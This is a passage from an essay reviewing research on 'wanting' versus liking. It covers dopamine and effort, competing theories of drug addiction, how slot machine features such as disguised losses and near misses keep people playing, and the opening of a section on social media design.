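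Evidence for the model in people is mixed. *What Can Reinforcement Learning Models of Dopamine and Serotonin Tell Us* describes an experiment by Beierholm and colleagues in which people responded faster when they had been getting rewards at a higher rate. This effect was stronger in people who had taken levodopa, which raises dopamine. But *Dopamine Manipulation Affects Response Vigor Independently of Opportunity Cost* (2016) reports that changing dopamine affected how vigorously healthy people responded, but not through the value of their time.

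In *Dopamine promotes instrumental motivation, but reduces reward-related vigour*, Grogan, Sandhu and colleagues measured the speed of eye movements in people with Parkinson's disease. Patients moved their eyes more vigorously for rewards that depended on their performance when they were on medication, and for guaranteed rewards when they were off it. The model seems to predict the opposite for guaranteed rewards, because these raise the average reward rate, so they should speed people up through dopamine.

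Even if the model is wrong about dopamine, it gives us a reason not to treat speed as a measure of how much someone values what they are doing. In the model, a hungry rat grooms faster than a full one, even though grooming is no more valuable to it, because each second spent grooming delays a meal that hunger has made more valuable.

### Working harder without enjoying it more

The most widely used human version of Salamone's choice is the Effort Expenditure for Rewards Task, or EEfRT. Treadway, Buckholtz and colleagues (2009) introduced it in *Worth the 'EEfRT'?* as a way to measure "wanting". On each trial, people choose between an easy task and a hard one. The easy task requires 30 button presses with the index finger in 7 seconds and can win them $1.00. The hard task requires 100 presses with the little finger of the weaker hand in 21 seconds and can win them between $1.24 and $4.30.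 Before choosing, people learn whether completing their chosen task will give them a 12%, 50% or 88% chance of winning the money.

Among 61 participants, those who scored higher on an anhedonia questionnaire chose the hard task less often. Ability can't explain much of this, since everyone completed at least 96% of their trials. But Treadway and colleagues acknowledge that such questionnaires often mix a lack of motivation with a lack of pleasure, so we can't tell from the correlation which of the two matters. Someone may also choose the easy task to save time for better offers rather than to avoid effort, since a hard trial takes about twice as long as an easy one and people have only 20 minutes to play.

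Hahn, Molla and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of methamphetamine on human effort task performance*, used the EEfRT to test whether a drug that makes people work harder does so by making them feel better. They gave 96 healthy adults 20 milligrams of methamphetamine in one session and a placebo in another, without telling them which was which. People chose the hard task more often on methamphetamine, especially those who had rarely chosen it in a practice session. In that group, but not reliably in the others, the drug also lowered k, the model's estimate of how much effort mattered. This supports Salamone's view that dopamine reduces sensitivity to effort, although methamphetamine also acts on other transmitters.

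The drug also made people feel good. On a 100-point scale, their ratings of how much they liked its effects rose by an average of 76 points at their peak, compared with 27 on placebo. Hahn and colleagues had expected the people whose mood improved most to show the largest increase in effort, but found almost no relationship. The change in hard choices correlated at 0.007 with the change in euphoria and at −0.031 with liking the drug. With about 90 people, a weak correlation of up to about 0.2 remains possible, but a strong one is unlikely unless the measures were very noisy.

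This is good evidence that the extra work did not come mainly from a better mood. It is weaker evidence about "wanting" and liking for the same reward, because people worked for money but rated a drug. They might have enjoyed winning more on methamphetamine, but the study did not measure that.

Willingness to work therefore measures how strongly someone is motivated at the moment, relative to the effort required and the alternatives. By itself, it can't show how much pleasure the reward will give, whether it will benefit the person, or why motivation has changed. Periche-Tomas and colleagues describe how stimulating adenosine receptors in rats' nucleus accumbens also shifts them from pressing a lever to eating free chow. In Korb's experiment, an opioid blocker reduced people's grip force for food about as much as a dopamine blocker did.

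A person's lack of effort may not mean a lack of enjoyment. *Brain mechanisms underlying apathy* by Le Heron, Holroyd and colleagues (2018) includes an interview with a patient who had disease of the brain's small blood vessels. She used to read, sew and knit, but now mostly watched television. Asked what was stopping her from reading, she answered "absolutely nothing" and then, "I can't be bothered". Yet she said she was in a good mood, laughed about annoying her husband, and very much enjoyed going to the cinema when her daughter took her.

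## Is addiction wanting without liking?

The patient with apathy rarely pursued things she enjoyed. People with addictions may do the reverse and pursue a drug far more than they enjoy it. Until the 1990s, most researchers explained addiction by saying that people start taking a drug because it feels good and continue because stopping feels bad. But nicotine is highly addictive even though it produces little euphoria, and cocaine is addictive even though withdrawal from it is fairly mild. Many people also return to a drug months after their withdrawal symptoms have ended.

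In *The neural basis of drug craving*, Robinson and Berridge (1993) proposed incentive-sensitization theory, which attributes addiction to a lasting increase in "wanting". They argue from three premises:

1. Repeated, intermittent use of addictive drugs sensitizes the mesolimbic dopamine system in vulnerable people, so the system responds more strongly to drugs and their cues.
2. This change lasts for months or years after drug use stops.
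3. The mesolimbic dopamine system produces "wanting", not liking.

If all three are true, drug cues should attract vulnerable people more and more strongly, and should still attract them long after they quit. This could happen even if they enjoy the drug no more than they did at first.

### Do drugs sensitize the dopamine system?

Rats with damage to the dopamine system on one side of the brain turn in circles when they receive amphetamine. *The psychology and neurobiology of addiction* (Robinson and Berridge, 2000) describes an experiment in which such rats received ten injections of the same dose, three or four days apart, and turned more and more with repeated injections. This growing response to the same dose is called sensitization, and it is strongest when the doses are large and far apart. Some rats sensitize quickly and others hardly at all, depending partly on their genes, hormones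 and past stress.

Some researchers thought that rats behaved as if addicted only when they could take cocaine for six or more hours a day, and critics objected that these rats showed no sensitization. Robinson and Berridge report that later studies did find sensitization in these rats 30 days after the cocaine stopped, and they think tolerance had temporarily hidden it. Rats that take cocaine in short, spaced binges, as many people do, show marked sensitization and more addiction-like behavior than rats with continuous access.

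In people, the evidence comes mostly from brain scans. Drug cues often produce unusually strong activity in the mesolimbic system of people with addictions, but not every study finds a difference. *Brain responses to anticipating and receiving beer* found no reward-related abnormality in dependent drinkers with an average age of about 22. They may not have been drinking long enough to develop one, or the abstract shapes used as cues may have been too loosely related to alcohol.

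Robinson and Berridge also attribute some negative results to the setting. Flight attendants who smoke typically feel little craving during a long flight, when they can't smoke, but begin to crave a cigarette as landing approaches. Being in a scanner may suppress craving in the same way. In one study, cocaine users who prepared the drug with their own equipment showed a sensitized dopamine response, while another study without the equipment found no such response. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, since a weak response can always be explained by the setting. A better test would give the same people the same drug in both settings.

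Some evidence suggests that reactions to drug cues persist in people. *Changes in neurobiological markers of reactivity to alcohol-related stimuli in alcohol-dependent patients* (2025) followed 154 patients through two years of outpatient treatment. The researchers measured the patients' startle reflexes while showing them pictures of alcohol, to gauge how salient the pictures were. These reflexes did not change significantly. This is consistent with drinking having caused a lasting change, but the patients might have reacted the same way before they ever drank heavily.

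The evidence for the third premise comes largely from experiments with sweet tastes. Drugs could be different, as music seems to be, so studies that follow people's wanting and liking for a drug as they become addicted are important to the theory.

### Liking does not have to fall

Some critics reject the theory because many addicted people still enjoy their drugs. Robinson and Berridge answer that "wanting" only has to grow more than liking does. They accept some blame for the misunderstanding, because a figure in their 1993 paper showed drug pleasure declining. The paper's introduction encouraged the same reading by listing, as one of the main features of addiction, that people often like drugs less as they want them more. But they also wrote in the paper that there was little objective evidence of such a decline. People may raise their dose because they tolerate a drug's unpleasant effects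 better, not because they enjoy it less.

If liking grew as much as wanting, that would count against the theory. The best test so far is *Subjective Responses to Alcohol in the Development and Maintenance of Alcohol Use Disorder*, by King, Vena and colleagues (2021). It began with 190 light or heavy drinkers in Chicago, aged 21 to 35. In one session they drank 0.8 grams of alcohol per kilogram of body weight, adjusted for sex, and in another they drank a placebo. They knew only that each drink might contain alcohol, a stimulant, a sedative, a placebo or some combination. Several times over the next three hours, they rated how much they liked the effects and whether they would like more of the drink. King's group repeated the test five and ten years later.

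After ten years, 39 of the 184 people still in the study had alcohol use disorder, a diagnosis based on symptoms such as craving and failed attempts to cut down. In the first test, these 39 had reported more liking and more wanting than the others. Over the decade, their wanting rose relative to the others' (p = 0.001). Their liking stayed high, and its apparent rise was not statistically significant (p = 0.104 in the paper's text, 0.068 in its table).

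This supports the theory, but less strongly than the phrase "wanting rose and liking did not" suggests. The estimated rise in wanting was about twice the rise in liking, 2.2 against 1.1 in the model's units, with standard errors of 0.7 and 0.6. The published analysis tests each rise separately, and the gap between them could partly be chance. The wanting question also asked about conscious desire after a drink, which differs from the pull of a cue. People who liked alcohol most at the start were more likely to develop the disorder, so pleasure may well help start an addiction even if it does not explain how the addiction grows.

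### Working for a drug that feels like nothing

Drug users sometimes work for doses that they can't feel, as Lamb and colleagues found with morphine and Marian Fischman found with cocaine. Fischman's volunteers chose cocaine over salt water at doses as low as 4 milligrams, too little for the experimenters to detect any effect, even on the heart and circulation. When someone asked Fischman what kept the volunteers pressing for what they took to be placebo, she answered, "I think cocaine is maintaining their behavior!"

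Neither pleasure that the users noticed nor a memory of pleasure from that dose can explain this choice. "Wanting" might explain it, but a drug might also directly strengthen whatever action comes before it, without making anything more attractive. Robinson and Berridge's 1993 paper describes a runway experiment with morphine in which rats ran faster and faster toward food, yet learned to avoid food paired with the drug. The experimenters suggested that morphine had strengthened the running regardless of what the rats felt about it. The low-dose studies also did not compare addicted people with casual users, so they can't show that sensitization caused the choices.

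Larger doses produce similar mismatches. Haney and colleagues gave cocaine users pergolide, which stimulates dopamine receptors. It lowered their ratings of feeling "high" and raised their ratings of "I want cocaine", but they took as much cocaine as before. Another drug halved some of cocaine's reported effects, again without changing how much cocaine people took.

These findings may partly reflect how researchers measure drug use. According to *Translational medications development for methamphetamine use disorder* (2026), medications change people's ratings of a drug more easily than they change how much of it people take. If so, a treatment could reduce both pleasure and motivation while studies detect only the loss of pleasure. Haney's result also casts doubt on ratings of wanting, because these rose while cocaine use stayed the same.

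### Gambling and shopping on Parkinson's medication

The drugs in these experiments could affect pleasure as well as motivation. Parkinson's patients provide a different kind of evidence, because they take dopamine drugs to help them move and some then develop compulsions unrelated to movement. Without medication, they are less likely than other people to abuse drugs or have behavioral addictions. But Robinson and Berridge report that up to 45% of patients on dopamine agonists, which stimulate D2 and D3 receptors directly, may develop strong new urges. Some gamble or shop compulsively, and others binge on food or pursue sex or pornography.

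Some patients crave levodopa itself and take far more than their doctors prescribe, sometimes visiting several neurologists to get it. Studies found that this desire can continue, and even intensify, just after a dose, which counts against withdrawal as the main cause. Researchers had first assumed that these patients wanted levodopa only when the previous dose had worn off. The patients did not necessarily like the drug more than other patients did. In one brain-imaging study, the amount of dopamine that levodopa released correlated with how compulsively patients wanted the drug but not with how much they liked it.

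This is the best human evidence that stimulating dopamine receptors can cause compulsive pursuit, because the urges appear after treatment starts in people who were unlikely to have them. It is weaker evidence about pleasure, since a correlation with how much patients wanted the medication does not show whether they enjoyed gambling or shopping more. Most patients do not develop compulsions, which fits the premise that only some people are vulnerable, but researchers would need to identify those people in advance to test it properly.

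### Withdrawal and distress

The neuroscientist George Koob argues that addicted people take drugs mainly to escape distress. His account builds on opponent-process theory, in which a drug first produces a pleasant response and the brain then produces an unpleasant one to restore balance. With repeated use, the unpleasant response grows and lasts longer, so the drug gives less pleasure and withdrawal feels worse. Koob attributes much of the distress to corticotropin-releasing factor (CRF), a stress chemical that acts in and around the amygdala.

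Koob's theory is most convincing for people with severe dependence on alcohol or opioids, who may feel terrible without the drug and need it to feel normal. It also explains why someone might keep using a drug they say they no longer enjoy. Robinson and Berridge accept that distress motivates much drug use but doubt that it is the central problem. People often crave cocaine most just after taking it, when withdrawal should be weakest. Some antidepressants cause withdrawal symptoms, but people do not usually seek out these drugs. Even CRF does not always signal distress. Food can trigger its release in the amygdala, and rats will seek out stimulation of CRF signals in some brain regions.

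Relapse long after withdrawal is not strong evidence against Koob's theory, which includes a low mood that can outlast the physical symptoms. A better test is whether pleasure fades and relief takes over as addiction becomes more severe. Pleasure did not fade in the Chicago drinkers, but Ray, Green and Grodin (2021) caution in *Neurobiological Models of Alcohol Use Disorder in Humans* that this group was relatively educated and had fairly mild problems. Of the 39 people with alcohol use disorder, only nine had a severe form. In a later study, *Haven't lost the positive feeling*, King, Vena and colleagues (2022) gave two doses of alcohol to 60 people with the disorder, who still reported pleasure and stimulation at both doses. That makes a general loss of pleasure unlikely, though it could still occur in the most severe cases.

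Another experiment fits both theories. Bujarski et al. (2017) gave 205 drinkers alcohol through a drip and asked how stimulated they felt and how much they craved a drink. Heavy drinkers who felt more stimulated also craved alcohol more, but dependent drinkers showed no such link. This could be because dependent people drink for relief, as Koob argues, or because their "wanting" no longer follows pleasure, as Robinson and Berridge argue. But the link was also missing among light-to-moderate drinkers, which neither theory obviously explains. Evidence that lasting relief from distress ends craving, even around drug cues, would favor Koob's theory.

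### Habit

Barry Everitt and Trevor Robbins, neuroscientists at Cambridge, propose that drug use begins as a deliberate pursuit and becomes a habit, by which they mean behavior that continues after its outcome has lost its value. They link the change to a shift of control toward the dorsolateral striatum, a brain region involved in learned sequences of movement. This could explain why people sometimes use a drug without craving it or even noticing. In the 1930s, the psychologist Edwin Guthrie apparently did not notice he was smoking until a visitor pointed it out. He had just eaten an apple and told the visitor that this was a splendid way to avoid smoking.

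There is also some human evidence. In *Left Ventral Caudate Functional Connectivity Mediates the Relationship Between Habitual Responding and Alcohol Use*, Fisher-Fox, Dzemidzic and colleagues link habitual responding on a laboratory task to drinking. They suggest that changes in the left ventral caudate, part of the striatum, may partly explain this link. But the habit theory concentrates on a different part, the dorsolateral striatum, and a correlation can't show that habits caused the drinking.

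Robinson and Berridge's main objection to the habit explanation is that addicted people have to improvise. Someone who needs to raise money, find a new dealer and negotiate a price can't rely on a fixed routine. They also argue that behavior can persist after a reward loses its value because a cue exerts a strong pull, so persistence alone does not show that the behavior is a habit. The involvement of the dorsolateral striatum is also ambiguous evidence, because stimulating it with dopamine or opioids can make cues more attractive to rats.

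Ordinary habits also don't feel compulsive. Everitt and colleagues suggest that addictive habits acquire a special "Must Do!" quality, but if that means an intense desire to act, their theory is much like incentive sensitization. Robbins instead compares the urge to those in Tourette's syndrome and doubts that it is motivational. The strongest evidence for the habit theory would be people who take a drug automatically in familiar surroundings, feel no pull from its cues, and stop as soon as getting it requires a new plan. Guthrie's cigarette may be such a case, but a day spent searching for heroin is not, because the search takes planning.

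### Too little dopamine

Nora Volkow, a psychiatrist who images the brains of people with addictions, emphasizes reduced dopamine function. Many scans show that addicted people have fewer available D2 receptors, and some studies find that drugs release less dopamine in them. If ordinary rewards produce too little response, a drug may be one of the few things still strong enough to motivate the person. Volkow and colleagues wrote in 2016 that addicted people no longer get the same euphoria from the drug.

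Robinson and Berridge reply that heavy drug use may itself reduce the number of receptors, as neurons compensate for repeated surges of dopamine. A shortage that appears only after addiction has developed can't have started the addiction, though it could help maintain it. Some studies find no shortage, and those that do often still find strong responses to drug cues in the same people. In one of Volkow's own studies, cocaine users who released more dopamine in the dorsal striatum when they saw cocaine cues felt more craving.

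Both sides may be partly right. A person's dopamine system could respond weakly to food or company and strongly to a drug cue, and either response would make the drug more attractive relative to everything else. The two theories differ most over what should happen if doctors raise dopamine. If a shortage drives drinking, raising dopamine should reduce drinking, at least when the treatment reaches the right receptors. Earlier trials had not settled this. *Efficacy and safety of varenicline and bupropion, in combination and alone* (2025) cites two small studies in which levodopa failed to help people with alcohol use disorder, and conflicting results for the smoking-cessation drug varenicline. Evidence that low dopamine function before first drug use predicts who becomes addicted would also help Volkow's case.

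### Choice with poor alternatives

Other researchers doubt that addiction needs a special mechanism of desire. The psychologist Gene Heyman stresses that most people who become dependent on drugs eventually quit, often without treatment and for ordinary reasons such as a job or a family. The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues that many people keep using drugs because the drugs relieve their suffering and they have few better options. The psychologist Lee Hogarth similarly argues that distress raises the value people expect from a drug, so they choose it more often. Unlike Koob, he doesn't think the distress has to come from withdrawal.

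Robinson and Berridge agree with much of this. Between 25 and 40% of people who try heroin become addicted to it, and many people who abuse drugs in their teens or twenties stop by their thirties or forties. They say that ordinary reasons may fully explain most people's drug use, and that their theory is about the minority who feel intense urges despite terrible consequences and a sincere wish to quit. This limit is reasonable, but it risks circularity. If we decide who is sensitized by looking at who fails to quit, sensitization can't explain the failure. Testing the theory requires a separate measure of sensitization, such as the brain's response to cues, that predicts who will relapse. Some studies report that such measures do predict relapse.

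Experiments with money can test how far choice depends on the alternatives. In *Reinforcing and subjective effects of morphine in human opioid abusers*, Heishman, Schuh and colleagues let people work for either morphine or cash. When the cash reward was raised to $2, they worked less for the lowest dose that had previously motivated them, but not for the highest dose. So even experienced opioid users respond to alternatives. The fact that they did not work less for the highest dose does not show compulsion, because $2 may have been too little to compete with it.

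Choice theories would gain strong support if better jobs, housing and relationships, or relief from distress, led even people with the strongest responses to drug cues to stop using drugs. If these people kept relapsing even when they had good alternatives and felt well, mostly after encountering drug cues, incentive sensitization would explain their drug use better.

### Can a choice be compulsive?

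Evidence that addicted people respond to money and family has led some theorists to conclude that addiction is never compulsive. Whether they are right depends on what compulsion means. Aristotle's example of compulsion was a person carried off by the wind, who contributes nothing to the movement. Drug use is different, because people hide it from the police, postpone it until after work, and sometimes refuse drugs they are offered.

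Robinson and Berridge propose a weaker sense of compulsion, which they call motivational compulsion, in which a strong desire influences a person's choices without taking away their ability to choose. The person may resist at one moment and give in at another, and may respond to threats and rewards throughout. They compare this to starvation. Starving people think and dream about food and find it almost irresistible when it is in front of them, but they can still decide not to eat a particular meal.

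Someone recovering from addiction can resist nearly every urge to take a drug and still probably relapse. Suppose they have a 99% chance of resisting each urge, independent of the others. The chance of resisting 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, and the chance of resisting 300 in a row is about 5%. If stress reduces the success rate to 95%, the chance of resisting just 20 in a row is about 36%. Real urges are not independent, since people can learn to avoid cues and one lapse can make the next more likely.

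Someone who thinks addiction is a choice can accept all of this. Every relapse in the example is still a decision, and most people sometimes give in to temptations they meant to resist. Calling an especially strong temptation a compulsion seems to require a threshold, and Robinson and Berridge do not say exactly where it is. They do distinguish addiction from ordinary temptation, because sensitization can make the desire much stronger without the person expecting more pleasure or relief. They also acknowledge that poor self-control can add to the problem, because the brain regions that restrain urges often work less well in people with addictions.

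Both sides can accept that people with addictions can respond to reasons, and that some of them face unusually strong and frequent urges. I think these facts matter more than the word.

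## How do gambling machines keep people playing?

A slot machine delivers no drug, yet some people play it compulsively even while they are losing. Psychiatrists diagnose gambling disorder when repeated gambling causes serious impairment or distress. *Neurobiological underpinnings of reward anticipation and outcome evaluation in gambling disorder* (Linnet, 2014) explains that psychiatrists used to class the disorder as a problem of impulse control and now class it as an addiction. The most familiar explanation for why people keep playing is that the machine pays out unpredictably.

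### Rewards that come at random

A schedule of reinforcement is a rule for which responses earn a reward. On a fixed ratio schedule, the reward comes after a set number of responses, such as every tenth lever press. On a variable ratio schedule, the number varies around a fixed average. Slot machines work nearly the same way, except that every spin has the same chance of paying, whatever happened before.

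When rewards stop, animals and people usually take longer to give up if the rewards used to come unpredictably. One reason is that the change is harder to notice. A rat that has been rewarded on every tenth press can suspect a change as soon as the tenth press earns nothing. If each press instead has a one-in-ten chance of earning a reward, 20 failures in a row will happen 12% of the time by luck. That probability doesn't fall below 1% until 44 failures. Another possible reason is that an animal that has often felt frustrated just before a reward learns to keep going when frustrated. Neither explanation requires the animal to want or enjoy the reward more.

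This helps to explain why a gambler plays on through a losing streak. But a slot machine never stops paying altogether. Consider one that returns 90% of the money bet, with these payouts on a $1 spin:

| Payout | Chance | Contribution to the average return |
|---|---|---|
| $10 | 4% | $0.40 |
| $2 | 20% | $0.40 |
| $0.50 | 20% | $0.10 |
| Nothing | 56% | $0 |

The machine pays something on 44% of spins and keeps an average of 10 cents per spin. After ten spins, about 35% of players will be ahead. At one spin every six seconds, a player makes 600 spins in an hour and loses $60 on average. About 11% of players will be ahead after that hour, and fewer than 1% will be after five hours. Someone who brings $100 and plays until it is gone will get about 1,000 spins on average, because they also bet their payouts.

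### Can uncertainty itself increase "wanting"?

Slow extinction occurs after rewards stop, but a newer claim is that uncertainty also makes a cue more attractive while rewards are still coming. Robinson and Berridge describe experiments in which rats showed stronger sign-tracking toward a cue followed by a reward half the time than toward one always followed by a reward. The food did not depend on the rats' behavior, so they were not persisting with an action that had once produced food.

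The equation for incentive salience does not predict this. If food worth 10 follows a lever half the time, the lever's learned value should settle around 5, making it half as attractive as a lever that always precedes food. Heck and colleagues point out this conflict and review several explanations. One is that prediction errors never disappear. Here, food always produces an error of about +5 and its absence an error of about −5, so dopamine neurons keep responding. Another is that an unreliable cue acts as a challenge, and the body's stress systems mobilize effort and indirectly raise dopamine. A third is that the animal is exploring the cue to find out when it predicts food. General excitement is less likely, because in some experiments uncertainty made animals approach the food dish less.

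It is less clear that animals prefer uncertain rewards when they have a choice. In *What motivates gambling behavior?*, Anselme and Robinson (2013) wrote that mammals and birds tend to choose uncertain food over certain food, sometimes even when they get less food that way. But the 2026 review by Heck's group, which Anselme co-wrote, concludes that animals almost never do. If the later conclusion is right, uncertainty can draw animals more strongly to a cue without making them more likely to choose the gamble.

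Anselme and Mike Robinson suggest an evolutionary reason for the stronger pull. Food in nature is hard to predict, and an animal that lost motivation after every failed search would soon stop looking. Their explanation is plausible, but it would also account for slow extinction, so it is weak evidence that the two effects have different causes.

Uncertainty may also have lasting effects. Anselme and Robinson report that rats that began with eight days of highly uncertain rewards still responded more strongly to the cues at least 20 days later, although the rewards had gradually become more predictable. Rats that began with eight days of certain rewards showed no such effect when uncertainty came later. *Chronic exposure to a gambling-like schedule of reward predictive stimuli* describes an experiment by Singer and colleagues in which rats pressed a lever for saccharin in 55 daily sessions.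 Some earned it on every twentieth press, and others after a varying number of presses that averaged 20. The groups later moved equally after a salt-water injection, but after a low dose of amphetamine, the variable group's increase in movement was 50% greater. Because the experimenters assigned the schedules at random, this is good evidence that unpredictable reward can sensitize a rat's response to a drug that raises dopamine, but it does not show that the rats became compulsive.

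### Dopamine in people with gambling disorder

Evidence from people is weaker, partly because the studies are small. Linnet reviews a brain-imaging study in which the ventral striatum, which includes the nucleus accumbens, responded more strongly to expected gains in 15 people with gambling disorder than in 16 controls. The groups did not differ when the outcome arrived. In another study, 12 people with the disorder responded less to winning than 12 controls did, and the response was weaker in those with more severe symptoms. Linnet's own group measured dopamine release in 18 people with gambling disorder and 16 controls during a card game. Among the gamblers, release was greatest in those whose chances of good and bad results were closest to even. The controls showed no such pattern.

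Linnet interprets the strong response to expected gains as more "wanting" and the weak response to wins as less liking. The second interpretation is doubtful, because on Robinson and Berridge's own theory, a weaker response in a dopamine-rich region does not indicate less pleasure. The response could also be weaker because these people had expected to win, which would make the prediction error smaller.

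Gambling disorder is a useful test of incentive sensitization because gambling involves no drug that might alter the brain directly. Linnet found no evidence that gamblers have the reduced dopamine receptor availability reported in people with drug addictions. Robinson and Berridge cite a study in which problem gamblers released more dopamine than other people after taking amphetamine, as sensitization would predict. But the researchers tested people who already gambled, so the difference may have existed before they started. According to *When cues take the wheel*, relatively few studies have examined sign-tracking in gambling disorder, so there is limited evidence that gamblers respond to casino cues the way rats respond to levers.

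### Losses disguised as wins

In the example above, a fifth of the spins pay 50 cents on a $1 bet. The player loses 50 cents on each of these spins, but a modern machine typically flashes the matching symbols and chimes as it counts up the payout. Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues (2010) named these outcomes in *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines*. They occur mostly when a player bets on many lines of symbols at once, because one line can pay while the rest lose.

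Dixon's group used a freedom of information request to get the design documents for a game called Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, and analyzed all 259 million possible outcomes. Someone who bets on one line wins on 5.1% of spins and never has a disguised loss. Someone who bets on all 15 lines wins on 14.2% of spins and has a disguised loss on another 18.4%. The 15-line player gets the winning sounds and lights on about a third of spins, and more than half of those spins pay back less than the bet.

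The researchers then gave students who were new to slot machines money to play the game at $3.75 a spin. Sensors on the students' fingers recorded sweating, which is a sign of arousal but not necessarily of pleasure. In the 40 students with usable recordings, disguised losses produced about as much arousal as wins, and both produced more than ordinary losses. However, the students' hearts slowed more after real wins than after disguised losses.

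A later experiment, Dixon, Stange and colleagues (2017), in *Dark Flow, Depression and Multiline Slot Machine Play*, tested 136 regular players in a Canadian casino. Each played 250 spins on one line and 250 spins on 20 lines. Both games cost 20 cents a spin and returned 92.4%, so each cost the player $3.80 overall. The outcomes were very different:

| Outcome in 250 spins | One line | 20 lines |
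|---|---|---|
| Nothing back | 237 | 168 |
| Disguised loss | 0 | 49 |
| Real win | 13 | 33 |

On average, the players reported enjoying the 20-line game more, and about three quarters preferred it. They also pressed the spin button about as hard after a disguised loss as after a small win, and harder than after an ordinary loss. The preference might come from the extra real wins as well as the disguised losses, but it can't come from a better return.

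Changing the sounds is a better test of the disguise. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) replaced the cheerful sounds after disguised losses with negative ones. Players usually wait longer to spin again after a win than after a loss. With the negative sounds, their pauses after disguised losses became more like those after ordinary losses. Sound can also affect what players remember. Pacific Standard's *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* reports that players in another of Dixon's experiments won 28 times, but estimated 33 wins with the sound off and 36 with it on.

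These players seem to have enjoyed the game more, rather than simply wanting something they disliked. Their extra enjoyment seems to have come partly from sounds that gave them a false impression of how they were doing, so even an accurate measure of liking would be a poor guide to whether the game was good for them.

### Near misses

A near miss is a loss that looks almost like a win, such as two cherries and a lemon. Clark, Lawrence and colleagues tested the effects of near misses with a two-reel game in *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry* (2009). Either the player or the computer chose a picture on the left reel, and the player won 50 pence if the right reel stopped on the same picture. Players won on one spin in six and had a near miss, with the reel stopping one position away, on two in six.

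After each result, 40 volunteers rated how pleased they were with it and how much they wanted to continue. When they had chosen the picture themselves, near misses pleased them less than other losses but gave them a stronger desire to continue. Wanting and liking seem to have moved in opposite directions here.

In a second group of 15 people, the ventral striatum, which responded to wins, was also more active after near misses than after other losses. This happened whether or not the player had chosen the picture, but the desire to continue rose only when they had, so striatal activity alone can't explain the desire. Clark and colleagues suggest that players mistake a near miss for a sign of growing skill. A basketball player whose shots land closer to the hoop has good reason to keep practicing, but on a slot machine a near miss gives no information about the next spin.

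The finding that near misses are less pleasant than other losses has not held up well. *The near-miss effect in online slot-machine gambling* (Palmer, 2022) repeated the ratings in two online experiments. Near misses again made people want to continue, but in both experiments people rated them as more pleasant than other losses. If near misses are both more motivating and more pleasant, they are not an example of wanting without liking.

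The evidence on whether near misses make people gamble more is mixed. After a near miss, people in Palmer's other experiments spun again sooner and placed larger bets. But FORRT's *Increased Urge to Gamble Following Near-Miss Outcomes May Drive Purchasing Behaviour*, an entry in a database of replications, describes a scratch-card study in which near misses increased the urge to gamble without affecting how many people bought more cards.

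Pisklak, Yong and Spetch (2019), in *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines*, found inconsistent evidence on whether near misses keep people playing longer. In the most cited experiment, people who had seen near misses on 30% of spins kept playing for about 10 spins after wins stopped, while those who had seen them on 15% or 45% kept playing for about 6 or 7. Other researchers later failed to reproduce this pattern. In another well-known experiment, a near miss came before every win, so near misses predicted wins, which they don't do on an ordinary machine.

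Pisklak and colleagues then ran their own tests. After students had played 300 spins of a simple game, the researchers secretly replaced all wins with either near misses or losses that looked less like wins. The 178 students who kept playing did not play reliably longer with near misses, and neither did pigeons in a similar experiment. But even a signal that had reliably preceded food did not prolong pigeons' pecking once the food stopped, so the method might miss a real effect. Near misses probably increase the urge to play and can influence the next bet, but it is uncertain whether they make people play longer overall.

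### Speed and stakes

Slot players typically spin every three to six seconds, according to Dixon's 2010 paper. On the $1 machine above, spinning every three seconds instead of every six raises the average loss from $60 to $120 an hour. Fast play also leaves little time between one result and the next bet.

Regulators can slow this loss. In Britain, online slot spins have had to last at least 2.5 seconds since 2021, and in 2025 the government capped stakes at £5 a spin, or £2 for people aged 18 to 24. Under these limits, someone who bets £5 every 2.5 seconds at a 90% return will still lose an average of £720 an hour.

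Whether a stake limit reduces harm depends on how people respond to it. It helps someone who plays for an hour and then goes home, but someone who plays until the money runs out will lose the same amount more slowly, and halving the stake will roughly double their time at the machine. A good test of a limit would therefore track heavy gamblers' total losses and hours across all the games they play, since they might also switch games.

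Anselme and Robinson propose a different remedy, letting gamblers win more often than they lose, but only very small amounts. They expect less uncertainty to make people less inclined to keep playing. The casino experiment gives some reason to doubt this, because most players preferred the game with smaller and more frequent payouts.

### Playing to keep playing

The anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll studied machine gambling in Las Vegas for her book *Addiction by Design* (2012). As Anselme and Robinson summarize her findings, some people play for the sake of playing, not to win, and value a win mainly because it lets them play longer. Schüll calls the state they seek "the zone", in which nothing outside the game matters. One of the designers she interviewed told her that "positive reinforcement hides loss".

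Dixon's group calls this absorption "dark flow". In the 2017 experiment, players rated statements about absorption, such as "I lost track of time" and "I forgot everything around me", and about enjoyment, such as "I felt happy". On the 20-line game, the severity of a player's gambling problems correlated with absorption at 0.57 but with enjoyment at only 0.09, which could easily be chance. People with serious problems were much more absorbed than other players but did not reliably enjoy the game more.

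This is what we might expect if their gambling depended more on "wanting" than on liking. But absorption doesn't measure "wanting", and a question about happiness may miss relief. Players with more symptoms of depression also reported more absorption, with a correlation of 0.51. Some problem gamblers told the researchers that they stopped thinking about the sadness in their lives only when immersed in slots. The machine gives these players something they value, even if the losses later make their lives worse. Anselme and Robinson also cite gamblers who describe euphoria like that of drug users, so it is unlikely that gamblers generally play without liking it.

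The correlations can't show whether depressed people seek absorption or whether gambling losses make absorbed players depressed. Following the same people over time could help answer this. If they gamble to escape, they should play most when they feel bad, feel better while playing, and lose interest when their mood improves for other reasons. If "wanting" drives them, the sights and sounds of a machine should attract them even when they feel good, and even after sessions that brought no relief. Someone might also start playing for relief and later feel drawn to the machines even when there is nothing to escape from.

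## Are social media apps built to be wanted more than liked?

Most social media apps are free and earn money from advertising. The longer people stay, the more advertisements they see, so companies have good reason to test which features keep people in the app. But a test that compares only time spent with and without a feature can't show why people stay longer. They may enjoy the app more, feel more drawn to it, or find it harder to stop.

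### What the features do

Infinite scroll loads new posts before the user reaches the bottom of the page. Older websites made people click to the next page, which took a little effort and gave them a moment to consider stopping. Autoplay goes further by starting the next video for the user, who then has to act to stop watching.

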